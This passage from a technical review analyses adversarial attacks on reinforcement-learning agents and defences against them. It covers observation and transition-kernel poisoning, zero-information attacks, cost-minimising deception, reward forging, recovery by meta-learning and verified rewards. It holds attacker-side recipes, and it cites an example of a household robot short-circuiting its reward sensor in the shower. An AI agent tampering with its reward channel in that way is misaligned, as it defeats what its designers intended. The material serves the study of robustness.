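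No memoryless policy is best from all three states. Only an agent that always takes action 1 can earn 100 from states 2 and 3, because any policy that sometimes takes action 2 gives the attacker a label that triggers action 2. But that agent earns nothing from state 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of an optimal policy, as one that is best from every state, probably doesn't suit this problem. They leave open whether memory would help.

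### What memory can and cannot do

Memory makes a large difference if the agent knows where it starts. An agent that starts in state 1 can take action 2 once, then action 1 every time after that. It earns the full 100 without looking at the labels, and only has to remember whether it has made its first move. An agent that starts in state 2 or 3 can take action 1 every time and also earn 100.

If the agent doesn't know where it starts, memory can't give it a policy that is best from every state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove this with the same task. To earn anything from state 1, the agent must take action 2 after seeing "1" some number of times in a row. But an attacker can show the same sequence to an agent that is really in state 3, which then takes action 2 at the wrong moment and earns less than 100. The proof assumes that the agent remembers its observations and actions but does not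 see its rewards.

They also prove that a best policy does exist once the probability of each starting state is fixed. The attacker then has a strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with it. For example, if the three states are equally likely, the agent should always take action 1, for an average of 66.7. The attacker can keep the agent from averaging more than this by showing the same label every time.

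Memory can help either the attacker or the agent. In Kaplowitz and colleagues' two-step example, giving it to both sides lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, it raised the agent's value from 0.759 to 0.817, compared with 0.857 without an attacker. For Freeway, they looked 12 decisions ahead and had to make the starting position uncertain, because with the game's usual start the agent could play a fixed sequence of moves that was optimal whatever it saw, and false observations had no effect.

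### The cost of finding the best defence

The algorithm that Kaplowitz and colleagues used can find an equilibrium to any chosen accuracy, but it is slow. In randomly generated games, every two steps added to the game made the algorithm 20 to 30 times slower. A game with ten steps and four actions took about 37 minutes on one processor core.

McMahan and colleagues show that no algorithm for finding the best defence is likely to be fast on every task that allows observation attacks. Any partially observable task in which each state s produces a fixed observation o(s) can be recast as an observation attack. The agent's true observation becomes s, and the attacker can replace it only with o(s). The best defence is then the best policy for the original task, so any method that finds the best defence also solves these partially observable tasks. Solving them is NP-hard, even approximately and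 even if the agent uses no memory.

This argument allows only one possible attack, so the attacker has no choice to make. The defender's difficulty comes from having to act without seeing the state, so it disappears when the attacker can change only actions, rewards or true states. The result also describes the worst case, and some tasks have easy defences.

The ten-by-ten lava grid is one of them. The agent needs at least 18 of its 20 steps to walk from the top left corner to the bottom right, and earns 1 for reaching the goal and 1 for each later step it stays there. Each step into lava subtracts 20, so the totals of −100 and −160 under the attacks on observations and actions are equivalent to five and eight such steps. Under the attack on true states, the total is 0 because the agent never reaches the goal.

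The best defence still earns 3 because the safe path is as short as the original one. The agent doesn't need memory or randomness on this path because the attacker can't deceive it there. If the shortest safe path had been two moves longer, the agent would have reached the goal on its last step and earned only 1. The defence also depends on knowing which cells are safe. McMahan and colleagues warn that even an optimal defence may be of little use against a very powerful attacker, and recommend better detection to limit what the attacker can do unnoticed.

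## Attacks that leave the defender no information about the true environment

An attacker that randomizes its deception and hides the outcome can prevent a defender from identifying the true environment, even if the defender knows the attacker's probabilities. Lu and colleagues base their "provably invincible" attack on this principle. They extend the guessing game to any finite number of environments, assign each deception a cost, and derive a minimum loss for such a defender.

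### How the attack works

At the start of each run, the environment draws its true transition kernel X from a known list with known probabilities p(X), and the attacker then draws a kernel Y with probability P(Y | X). The true kernel remains X through training and deployment, but the attacker makes the environment behave like Y throughout training. In one example with three kernels, when the first is the true one, the attacker shows the agent the first, second or third with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

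The agent's experience tells it only about Y. To learn about X, the defender has to use Bayes' rule:

P(X | Y) = p(X) P(Y | X) / Σ p(X′) P(Y | X′), summed over all possible kernels X′.

In the air-defence example, A's coin toss determines what B's drones meet. If they meet a defence, the probability that A has an unlimited one is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, the same probability B assigned before sending the drones.

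The defender then chooses the policy with the lowest expected regret, given these probabilities. Regret depends on where the agent starts, so Lu and colleagues count the largest regret over all starting states, written ‖·‖∞:

R = E ‖V_X^{π*(X)} − V_X^{π*(·|Y)}‖∞.

Here π*(X) is the best policy for the true kernel and π*(·|Y) is the policy that the defender chooses after seeing Y.

The attacker wants R to be high, but its main method is to minimise mutual information instead:

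minimise I(X;Y) subject to E[C(X → Y)] ≤ B,

where C(X → Y) is the cost of showing Y when the truth is X, and B is the attack budget. The same kind of problem occurs in rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. An engineer who compresses a picture wants to use as few bits as possible while keeping the average distortion below a limit. The attacker wants Y to contain as few bits as possible about X while keeping the average cost below a limit. With a large enough budget, it can reach zero bits by making the probabilities of the false kernels the same whatever the true kernel is.

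### Why the defender must lose something

The main theorem assumes that each possible kernel has a different optimal policy and that any other policy loses more than a fixed amount ε from at least one starting state.

The proof treats the defender's choice of policy as a guess about the kernel. If the chosen policy is optimal for one of the kernels, that kernel is the guess. If it isn't optimal for any of them, the proof picks the kernel whose best policy has the closest values. Whenever the guess is wrong, the defender's policy can't be optimal for the true kernel, because in that case the guess would have been right. The defender then loses more than ε. Its expected regret is therefore at least ε times the probability of a wrong guess. No rule for guessing X from Y is wrong less often than the best decoder, which always names the most probable kernel. If the best decoder is wrong with probability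 P_e, then

R ≥ ε P_e.

In the two-room task, the least harmful deterministic mistake is to press the wrong button only in room 1. The agent then moves back and forth between the rooms and loses 7.21 when it starts in room 1, so ε is about 7.2. If the attacker reveals nothing and the two wirings are equally likely, P_e is one half and the regret must be at least 3.6. The best deterministic policy assumes one of the wirings is correct. It loses 8.66 if that assumption is wrong, or 4.33 on average, so the theorem's lower bound is a useful estimate here.

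The theorem doesn't cover defenders that choose actions at random. A policy that presses the wrong button once in a million steps is not optimal but loses almost nothing, so no positive ε exists for random policies. Random policies help only a little in this task, where the hedging policy from the guessing game has a regret of 4.17.

A more direct argument also covers random policies. At zero information, the defender gains nothing by responding differently to different false kernels, so it can use one policy for all of them. If no single policy, random or not, is optimal for every possible true kernel, the lowest average regret must be above zero. This holds even if some true kernels share an optimal policy, but the size of the regret has to be calculated for each task.

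### How much Fano's inequality guarantees

To relate P_e to mutual information, Lu and colleagues use Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it with two questions. Suppose that someone has guessed which of M kernels is the true one. Asking whether the guess is right settles an uncertainty of H(P_e) bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P_e. If the guess is wrong, M − 1 kernels remain, and telling them apart takes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits. Together, these must cover all the uncertainty that remains after the defender has seen Y:

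H(P_e) + P_e log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y).

Lu and colleagues state the inequality with M in place of M − 1, which makes it easier to satisfy and so weakens the bound on P_e. They then replace H(P_e) by 1, the highest value it can take, to get a simpler formula:

P_e ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ M.

The table shows the minimum error that each form guarantees at zero information, when all the kernels are equally likely.

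| Form of the inequality | Two kernels | Six kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified formula | 0 | 0.61 |
| As stated in the theorem | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| With M − 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| True error of the best decoder | 0.50 | 0.83 |

With two kernels, the uncertainty H(X|Y) can't exceed 1 bit, so the simplified formula never guarantees any error. Scarlett and Cevher call this form meaningless for two hypotheses and recommend the one with M − 1. This matters because most of Lu and colleagues' experiments use two kernels. In the two rooms, the attack does the same damage whichever formula is used, but the guaranteed regret is 3.6 with M − 1, about 1.6 with the inequality as Lu and colleagues state it, and 0 with the simplified formula.

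When an attack leaves the defender no information about the true environment, the best decoder picks the kernel with the highest prior probability. Its error probability is exactly 1 − max p(X), so the inequality isn't needed.

Two general results limit what the defender can gain from more computation or more training runs. By the data processing inequality, nothing the defender computes from Y can contain more information about X than Y itself does. This holds for every learning algorithm, as long as X affects the training data only through Y. Second, if the true kernel stays the same over several training runs and the attacker makes an independent draw for each, the information from all the runs together is at most the sum of what each run provides. Runs that each leak nothing therefore leak nothing together, but a hundred runs that each leak 0.01 bits could together reveal up to 1 bit.

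### The three-state test

Lu and colleagues test the attack on a defender that plans with full knowledge of the attacker's probabilities. The task has three states in a circle and three actions (left, right and stay). Staying in state 2 earns 0.95, and every other move earns 0.2 or less. The two possible kernels are equally likely and differ in what each action does. Under either one, the best policy is to go straight to state 2 and stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is worth 9.5 from state 2 and 8.7 from the other two states.

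When the attacker chooses the false kernel by a fair coin flip, the paper reports that the defender's best policy is to press left in states 0 and 1 and stay in state 2, with a regret of 3.84, or 44.3% of the optimal value. These values are too low because the calculation stopped before converging. It gives 8.658 instead of 9.5 as the value of earning 0.95 on every step. With exact values, this policy has a regret of 4.29, slightly worse than the policy that is optimal under the first kernel, which presses left in state 0, right in state 1 and stay in state 2. That policy loses nothing if the first kernel is real. Under the second, it takes the agent to state 1 and keeps it there, earning 0.1 a step, so it is worth 1.1 from state 2 and loses 8.4. Its average regret is 4.20, or 44.2% of the optimal value, close to the reported percentage.

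The theorem guarantees much less in this task. Under either kernel, going from state 0 to state 2 through state 1 is a small detour that lowers the agent's return by 0.77. Since ε can't exceed the loss from the mildest mistake, the guaranteed regret is at most 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.39. The actual regret is more than ten times as high, because a defender that picks the wrong kernel usually makes a much worse mistake than this detour.

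### Choosing one policy for several kernels

Uncertainty about the kernel makes the defender's planning problem harder. With one known kernel, some policy is best from every starting state. Lu and colleagues use the two-room task to show that there may be no such policy when the kernel is uncertain. The table gives average values over the two wirings.

| Policy | From room 0 | From room 1 |
|---|---|---|
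| Bet on one wiring | 4.65 | 5.17 |
| Press the same button in both rooms | 1.41 | 5.89 |

Suppose the agent guesses that wiring 1 is the true one, so that button a moves it and button b keeps it in place. If it starts in room 0 and ever reaches room 1, the guess must be right, and it should press b to stay there. An agent that starts in room 1 has no such evidence, so it does better to press the same button in both rooms. This gives it an even chance of staying in room 1 for good. Otherwise it alternates between the rooms, which is still better than getting stuck in room 0.

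An agent that could change its policy during deployment would recognise the wiring after one press, but Lu and colleagues assume that the agent's uncertainty about the kernel never shrinks.

They also propose a version of policy iteration, a standard planning method that improves one action at a time, and prove that it can get stuck before reaching an optimal policy. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, identify a weakness of such methods. The agent's current state is evidence about which kernel is real, so a planner shouldn't give each kernel its prior weight in every state. Their algorithm instead weights each kernel by the joint probability that it is real and that the agent is in that state at that time.

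The three-state task shows the difference. Suppose the defender starts with the policy left, right, stay and considers changing its action in state 1 to left. Making this change once, then returning to the old policy, would lose 0.85 under the first kernel and gain 0.14 under the second, so policy iteration with equal weights rejects it. But under the old policy, the agent leaves state 1 at once and never returns under the first kernel, and stays there forever under the second. If all three starting states are equally likely, the agent's discounted time in state 1 is 28 times as great under the second kernel. When the kernels are weighted by this time, policy iteration accepts the change, which raises the average value from 5.0 to 5.2.

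Lu and colleagues describe the resulting policy (left, left, stay) as the best from every state, but from state 1 its average value is 4.79, compared with 4.85 for left, right, stay. The three-state task therefore has the same difficulty as the two rooms. The better policy also depends on how the defender measures success, because left, left, stay has the higher average value overall but left, right, stay has the lower worst-state regret.

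Averaging the kernels into one doesn't solve the problem. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static kernels, which are drawn once, from resampled kernels, which are drawn again at every step. In one example, an agent earns 1 on every step until it leaves its starting state, and then nothing. The probability that it stays for another step is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Redrawing this probability at every step is equivalent to using its average, 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is then 1 / (1 − 0.45) = 1.82. If the probability is drawn only once, the expected return is 2.56, because high probabilities of staying keep the agent earning for a long time.

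For resampled kernels, the defender can efficiently find the policy with the best average value by dynamic programming. For static kernels, as in Lu and colleagues' attack, finding that policy is NP-hard. Benyamine and colleagues note that planning for the worst kernel can be easier, but Bellman equations for that problem require the uncertainty in each state to be separate from that in the others. The two rooms don't meet this condition, because an agent that knows the wiring in one room also knows it in the other. In a large task, the defender may therefore have to use an approximate solution and lose more than the minimum.

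### The cheapest way to reveal nothing

Lu and colleagues' own cost example shows that a deterministic attack can do the same job as their random one for less. In the three-state task, they charge the attacker 1.5 for showing the second kernel when the first is real, and 2 for the opposite deception. The truth is free. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of these two deceptions, the average cost is

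0.5 × 1.5 p₁ + 0.5 × 2 p₂ = 0.75 p₁ + p₂.

The defender learns nothing if it is equally likely to see the second kernel whichever is real. That probability is p₁ when the first kernel is real and 1 − p₂ when the second is, so the condition is p₁ + p₂ = 1. The cost is then 1 − 0.25 p₁, which is lowest when p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. The attacker then always shows the second kernel, which is a deterministic, fixed many-to-one attack.

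The table compares five attacks, using exact values. A trusting defender follows the policy that is best for the kernel it saw in training. An informed defender knows the attacker's probabilities and chooses the policy with the lowest expected regret.

| Attack | Average cost | Information left | Trusting defender's regret | Informed defender's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the true kernel | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
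| Always shows the other kernel | 1.75 | 1 bit | 8.68 | 0 |
| Shows either kernel, by a fair coin | 0.875 | 0 | 4.34 | 4.20 |
| Always shows the first kernel | 1 | 0 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Always shows the second kernel | 0.75 | 0 | 4.48 | 4.20 |

Always showing the defender the other kernel takes the attacker the most effort. It does the most harm to a defender who trusts what it sees, but no harm to an informed defender. The last three attacks all leave the informed defender in exactly the same position.

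The same holds for any number of kernels and any costs. At zero information, the attacker shows each false kernel y with some probability q(y) that doesn't depend on the truth. Its expected cost is therefore

Σ q(y) E_X[C(X → y)],

a weighted average of what it would cost to show each y all the time. An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the attacker can always do at least as well by picking the cheapest y and showing nothing else. This constant-output attack is available whenever the attacker can make every possible environment look like the same one, as A can by never using an air defence against the drones.

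Randomizing helps an attacker with a smaller budget. Lu and colleagues apply the budget only on average, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can show the second kernel in two-thirds of the runs in which the first is real, and show the true kernel otherwise. The informed defender's regret is then about 2.98. A deterministic attacker with the same budget can only show the true kernel every time, which does no harm.

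Lu and colleagues calculate that the damage reaches its limit at a budget of 0.711 if the attacker chooses p₁ and p₂ to maximise regret, and at 0.7285 if it minimises mutual information. Both are below 0.75, the smallest budget that lets the attacker reveal nothing, because the defender can't always use a small amount of information. With exact values, the damage reaches its limit at a budget of about 0.70, where the attacker disguises the first kernel 94% of the time. A defender that sees the second kernel then gives the first a probability of just over 48%. It still does best with the policy for the first kernel, because wrongly choosing the policy for the second would cause more regret. The attack leaves about 0.03 bits of information, but the defender chooses the same policy as it would with none.

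A random attack may also seem less suspicious to a defender that hasn't been told about it. If the attack picks the kernel by flipping a fair coin, the defender sees each kernel half the time, just as it would in training without an attack. A constant output is as easy to notice as the messenger who always reports "heads". The defender in the theorem already knows about the attack, so this makes no difference there.

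### Random permutations

An attacker that can only rearrange state labels must know the true kernel to show the same kernel every time. Lu and colleagues recommend a secret random permutation when the attacker doesn't know the true kernel, because this method requires neither that knowledge nor control over the environment.

In one example, six equally likely kernels are all relabelled versions of one three-state kernel. The attacker applies a random permutation that turns the true kernel into each of the six with probability 1/6, whichever kernel is true. The resulting false kernel is therefore independent of the true one, and the best decoder is wrong with probability 5/6.

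If the attacker knows the true kernel, it again doesn't need randomness. It chooses whichever permutation turns the true kernel into the first of the six, so the defender always sees the first. Each permutation is one-to-one, but the overall mapping from true kernel to false kernel is constant. The attacker therefore needs a secret random choice only when its manipulations are one-to-one and it can't choose them based on the true environment.

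Even a secret random permutation hides only the names of the states. Suppose the list also contained six relabelled versions of a second kernel, in which moves succeed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. Relabelling doesn't change these probabilities, so the defender could tell which group of six the true kernel belonged to, and would learn 1 of the 3.58 bits needed to identify it.

The example also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because two of the six kernels have the same optimal policy. From left to right, the states are in the order 0, 1, 2 in the original kernel and 1, 0, 2 in one of the relabelled versions. The rewards are highest in state 2, and in every state they are highest for moving right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy in both kernels is to press right everywhere, so a defender that confuses the two has no regret. The attack still does harm overall,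 because with the order 2, 1, 0, pressing right takes the agent away from state 2.

### Experiments with agents that learn by trial and error

The proof assumes a defender that estimates the kernel and then plans with it, but Lu and colleagues also attack Q-learning agents, which never estimate the kernel. Their Block World task is a 12-cell grid in which the agent slips more often under one kernel than under the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 at one exit, −1 at the other and −0.04 for every action. The attacker flips a fair coin to choose which kernel the agent trains in.

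The random attack caused more regret than the deterministic attack, but the agent reversed the deterministic attack, whereas under the random attack it simply followed the policy it had learned. An informed defender might choose a compromise between the two policies. In the three-state task, this reduces regret only slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20. Lu and colleagues don't report the corresponding figure for Block World.

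In CartPole, the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to add a constant offset to the observations of a deep Q-network agent during training. Lu and colleagues plot the regret over 100 episodes for three defenders: one always uses the policy learned with one offset, one always uses the other policy, and one picks between the two at random. None of them looks for a policy that could cope with both conditions, or uses its first observation in deployment to check for an offset.

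In the permutation attack experiment, each of the 20 training episodes uses a new true kernel and a new permutation. The agent knows that the six possible kernels are equally likely, but not which one is the true kernel. The reported regret increases over the episodes.

The planning experiment is the best evidence that the attack works against an informed defender, because the researchers searched every deterministic policy the defender could use. The Q-learning experiments show that the attack harms particular agents, but they don't establish that every defence would fail.

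### Related work in 2026

Three of the four researchers behind a July 2026 conference talk also wrote the paper on invincible attacks, but the talk doesn't develop the attack further. *Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that deliberately change their own environment. In the main experiment, an agent can move the target that a simulated robot arm must reach. *Learn to Change the World* (2025) explores the same idea with the example of a robot that places stepping stones in a river.

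An attacker gains little by hiding which of several nearly identical environments is real, even if it hides this perfectly. A result from the talk helps to show why. Suppose that, for every state and action, two kernels never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any set of next states. If rewards depend only on the state and action, the value of any policy differs between the two kernels by at most γδV_max / (1 − γ), where V_max is the highest possible value. Applying this bound to each kernel's optimal policy shows that a defender that plans for the wrong kernel loses at most twice this amount. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a δ of 0.001, the defender's regret is at most 0.18 out of a possible value of 10.

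An agent that has already learned in the true environment may notice when an attacker replaces that environment with a false one. The agent could use Rani and Franceschetti's test, which checks value estimates for consistency. In the two rooms, reversing the buttons changes the expected value by 0.81 in room 0 and 1.37 in room 1. The test is guaranteed to detect the reversal only if the agent's earlier estimates are accurate to within 0.81 / 3.8, or about 0.21.

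## Rewards, clean data and prior knowledge as remaining defences

Even if an attacker perfectly hides the true environment during training, the defender still has its prior knowledge, may see true rewards, and will eventually act in the real environment. Each of these limits the damage, and an attacker needs more access or a larger budget to remove that limit.

### The most that false training data can cost

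Suppose the defender knows the prior probability p(X) of each possible environment X, and chooses a policy δ(Y) after seeing the training data Y. One option is to ignore Y and always choose the same policy. The defender's best choice is at least as good as that, so

max over δ of E[V_X^{δ(Y)}] ≥ max over π of E[V_X^π].

The right-hand side depends only on the prior, so the attacker can't push an optimal defender below this value, whatever Y it chooses. If Y is independent of X, the two sides are equal, which means a zero-information attack does as much damage to such a defender as any deception in training can. The defender can guarantee itself this value without knowing the attacker's rule, by discarding the training data.

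A defender that relies on its training can lose much more. The table gives exact values for the three-state task from Lu and colleagues and adds a case in which the first kernel is the true one 90% of the time.

| Defender and attack | Regret if the kernels are equally likely | Regret if the first has a probability of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the first kernel, under any attack | 4.20 | 0.84 |
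| Trusts its training, attacker flips a fair coin | 4.34 | 4.45 |
| Trusts its training, attacker always shows the other kernel | 8.68 | 8.90 |

Ignoring the training data removes four-fifths of the loss from the coin flip when the prior strongly favours one kernel, but hardly helps when the prior is even. The defender's prior also has to be right. If the defender acts as if the first kernel is the true one, but the second is true 90% of the time, its regret is 7.56. An attacker that can mislead the defender about the prior can therefore do more damage than one that can only corrupt its training.

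The limit also assumes that the attacker does not change the real environment and that the agent sees true states when it acts. If the attacker keeps hiding the state after deployment, the defender can guarantee only what it would earn without seeing the state. In the earlier task with states L and R, the value falls from 10 to 5 if the attacker also hides the rewards.

A defender that can't rule out any task or any corruption of the rewards has very little protection. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for false rewards, which may come from an attacker, a software bug or a faulty sensor. For any task with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a second task in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. For any corruption in the first task, some corruption in the second produces the same observed rewards, so an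 agent behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two tasks add up to t. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

In their example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false, but without further knowledge, it is just as possible that the shower reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is false.

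### Rewards that reveal the hidden state

When Lu and colleagues test a secret random permutation, the attacker changes the state labels but not the rewards. Their reward table for this experiment has nine different entries.

| Action | In state 0 | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| stay | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| right | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

A defender that knows this table can identify the true state from a single reward. If it sees the label "2", presses right and receives 2.3, it was in state 1, so "2" means state 1. Once it has visited two different states, it knows the whole permutation, because only one label remains for the third. It can then restore the true labels in all of its training data and estimate the true kernel. The labels and transitions alone carry no information about which of the six kernels is true, but with the rewards and enough transitions,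 the defender can recover all log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits.

We can reasonably assume that the defender knows the reward table, because it needs the rewards to plan. A defender that doesn't know it can still compare rewards before and after deployment. If the average reward was about 3 under label 0 in training and is about 3 under label 2 after deployment, the two labels probably refer to the same state.

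The proof that the attack is invincible assumes that the true kernel affects the training data only through the false one. True rewards violate that assumption when the attacker only relabels the states, but not when the attacker replaces the training environment itself, as in the two rooms with rewired buttons. In that case, the rewards depend on the moves the agent actually makes in the false environment, so they are consistent with the false kernel and contain no information about the true one.

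To keep rewards from revealing the true state, an attacker that permutes labels must also forge the rewards, which it can do by giving the agent the reward that belongs to the false label. If the agent spends equal time in each state, this changes two-thirds of the rewards. The average change over all steps is 0.89, which is large in a task where the best and worst actions in a state differ by only 0.3. The attacker must also know the reward table and see the agent's actions, so not needing to know the kernel becomes less of an advantage.

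The attacker could instead always report the reward for the middle state. This hides the state just as well and reduces the average change to 0.67 per step. But the rewards then no longer vary with the state, which a defender that knows the table would notice almost at once.

### One true transition

Lu and colleagues evaluate a policy that the defender fixes before deployment. This matters a lot in their three-state planning task, because the two kernels give different results for every action in every state. For example, pressing left moves the agent left under the first kernel and right under the second. All the moves are deterministic, so a defender that sees one true transition knows which kernel is real.

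A defender that can change its policy therefore loses value from at most one bad move. From state 2, where staying earns 0.95 a step, it should press stay. Under the first kernel, it stays there and loses nothing. Under the second, it earns 0.2 and moves to state 1, which is worth 8.7. Its return is then 0.2 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 8.03 instead of 9.5, a loss of 1.47. The table shows the best first action from each state.

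| Starting state | First action | Loss under the first kernel | Loss under the second kernel | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0 | 0.77 | 0.385 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 0.77 | 0.385 |
| 2 | stay | 0 | 1.47 | 0.735 |

Lu and colleagues measure regret as the largest loss over all starting states under each kernel. By this measure, the regret with one clean transition is 0.735, compared with the 3.84 they report for a fixed policy and the exact minimum of 4.20 for a deterministic policy. One clean transition therefore removes more than four-fifths of the damage, even though the attacker revealed nothing during training.

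An agent that plans for this kind of learning is called Bayes-adaptive. It keeps a belief b, the probability of each kernel given everything it has seen, and chooses actions that are good for both earning rewards and learning:

V(s, b) = max over a of Σ_X b(X) Σ_s′ X(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, b′)],

where b′ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken the move to s′ into account. In the three-state task, b′ gives one of the kernels a probability of 1 after a single move.

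Lu and colleagues exclude such agents in two ways. They define a policy as a fixed choice of action for each state, so it can't depend on past transitions. They also argue that the defender's belief stays ambiguous because the attacker corrupts its observations. This is true during training, but in their setup the attack ends with training, and the agent then sees transitions from the true kernel. Their assumption suits a deployed network that never updates and has no memory, but is less suited to other agents, such as B in the air-defence example, which could send a few attack drones first to see whether they meet a defence.

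Learning takes longer when the kernels differ only in their probabilities. In Lu and colleagues' grid task, the agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 under one kernel and 0.2 under the other. Away from walls, each move multiplies the odds in favour of the right kernel by four, or divides them by four if the outcome is misleading. A conclusion based on one move is wrong 20% of the time, and a majority vote over nine moves is wrong about 2% of the time. The agent still gains a great deal if it has many attempts at the task.

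In some tasks, the first mistake does too much damage for learning to help. If leaving state 2 ended the three-state task, an agent that made the wrong press there would lose at least 9.3. An agent starting in state 2 would make that mistake half the time, losing at least 4.65 on average, and the task would be over by the time it had learned the kernel.

An attacker that wants to stop the agent from learning has to remain active after deployment. Suppose the second kernel is real, but the attacker makes it look like the first. The agent starts in state 2 and keeps choosing "stay", but it actually moves around the circle, earning 0.2, 0.02 and 0.15 in turn, for a value of 1.25. To hide this, the attacker must keep showing "2", which is false on two of every three steps. If the agent sees its rewards, the attacker must also replace each one with 0.95, so it needs live control of both the observed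 states and the rewards for as long as the agent runs. The original attack needed access only to the training environment.

### Recovery after poisoned training

The three-state defender learns quickly because it already has a list of two kernels. Xu and colleagues designed their three-stage 2023 recovery method for agents that have no such list but can learn what a family of environments has in common.

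The first, preparation, takes place while the agents train. A server holds a model of the dynamics with parameters θ. Each agent i copies the model and improves it slightly on some of its own transitions:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where Lᵢ measures the model's prediction errors and α is the size of the update. The agent then tests the updated model on other transitions and sends only the resulting error to the server. The server adjusts θ to reduce the average of these errors. This is called meta-learning because the aim is to find a model that becomes accurate after a small update, instead of one that fits every environment at once.

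In the second stage, diagnosis, an agent fits this model to a few transitions from the real environment. In the third stage, recovery, it uses the fitted model to repair its poisoned policy. An agent that learns values uses simulated steps from the model to correct its value estimates. An agent that plans uses the model to compare sequences of actions, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again.

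The researchers tested the method on ten agents in a five-by-five grid of hilly terrain, where an agent's chance of moving to a neighbouring cell depends on the difference in height. The attacker changes the heights. When one of the ten agents was poisoned, the shared model repaired that agent's policy after two episodes of real experience, but a model the agent learned alone from the same two episodes did not.

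Meta-learning and a simpler server that averages the agents' models both worked with one poisoned agent. With five, the simpler server did somewhat worse, and with all ten it failed completely, while the meta-learned model still recovered the policy with only a slight loss. The false heights still follow the real rule that connects height to movement, so the model can learn that rule even from entirely poisoned data.

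In CartPole, the agents trained with a pole length of 0.5 and then balanced poles with lengths from 0.1 to 0.9. Agents that learned values reached almost the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes. Repairing the policy with a model learned in isolation made these agents perform worse than no repair, because errors in the model distorted their value estimates. The same repair helped the agents that planned, but less than the shared model did.

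This defence depends on prior knowledge that the agents learn together. An attacker could defeat it by changing the rules of an environment instead of its settings, but that requires much deeper access than changing a slope or a pole. The attacker could also compromise the server or falsify the agent's first episodes after deployment. Falsifying those episodes may take only a few false transitions, because the defence uses so little real data.

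### Paying for true rewards

Some defenders can obtain clean data, for example by auditing a result or using a secure connection. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) works out how much clean data a defender needs in a bandit problem.

Without verification, the attacker can pick a bad arm and change the reward of every other arm to 0. A good learning algorithm soon rates the other arms as worthless and tries them only occasionally, on the order of log T times in T rounds. The attacker therefore has to change only about that many rewards, yet the agent's regret grows in proportion to T. Rangi and colleagues show that an attack on UCB, a standard algorithm, can't succeed with a lower order of changes. UCB tries every arm at least log(T/2) times once T is large enough, even if every reward it receives is false.

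The defence also needs on the order of log T verified rewards. The agent verifies every reward in an initial phase, until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T. It then chooses that arm for the rest of the task and ignores the rewards, so the attacker cannot change its choices even by corrupting all of them.

For example, suppose two arms have average rewards that differ by 0.4, and the agent knows this gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, an agent that checks n rewards from each arm chooses the wrong arm with probability at most e^{−0.08n}. Checking 173 rewards per arm reduces this bound to about one in a million. Over a million rounds, the agent then verifies less than 0.04% of its rewards. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no sensible algorithm can restore the usual low regret with substantially fewer than log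 T checks, where T is the number of rounds.

The number of checks needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the arms' average rewards, so a fixed number may not be enough. If the attacker has no budget limit and the agent can make only N checks on K arms, the agent's regret on some task is at least cT√(K/N), where T is the number of rounds and c is a constant. With 200 checks, two arms and a million rounds, this is 100,000 times c, because 100 checks per arm can't reliably separate arms whose averages differ by much less than 0.1. If checks also count towards regret, the total is at least on the order of T^{2/3}, which is 10,000 for a million rounds.

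The attacker may also be limited in how much it can corrupt the rewards. If it must choose its false rewards before seeing which arm the agent picks, another of Rangi and colleagues' algorithms has regret on the order of the smaller of C and T/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. Here C is the total amount of corruption, T is the number of rounds and N is the number of checks. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√N is 10,000, so total corruption much above that gains the attacker nothing.

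These results concern bandits, and Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work. Verification may be harder in reinforcement learning because a reward depends on the agent's state, and the agent has to reach a state before it can check the reward there.

### Several views of the same reward

A defender may be unable to verify any single channel but have several that are unlikely to fail together. Everitt and colleagues study when this is enough. An agent that sees each state's reward only while it is in that state can do almost as badly as possible, even if only two states have false rewards and the agent can move freely. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, but the same observations could come from a task where that state is the worst and one that looked poor is the best. With ten suspect states, the worst-case loss approaches 0.9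 per step out of a possible 1. This happens even to an agent that knows some rewards may be false and tries to maximise the true ones.

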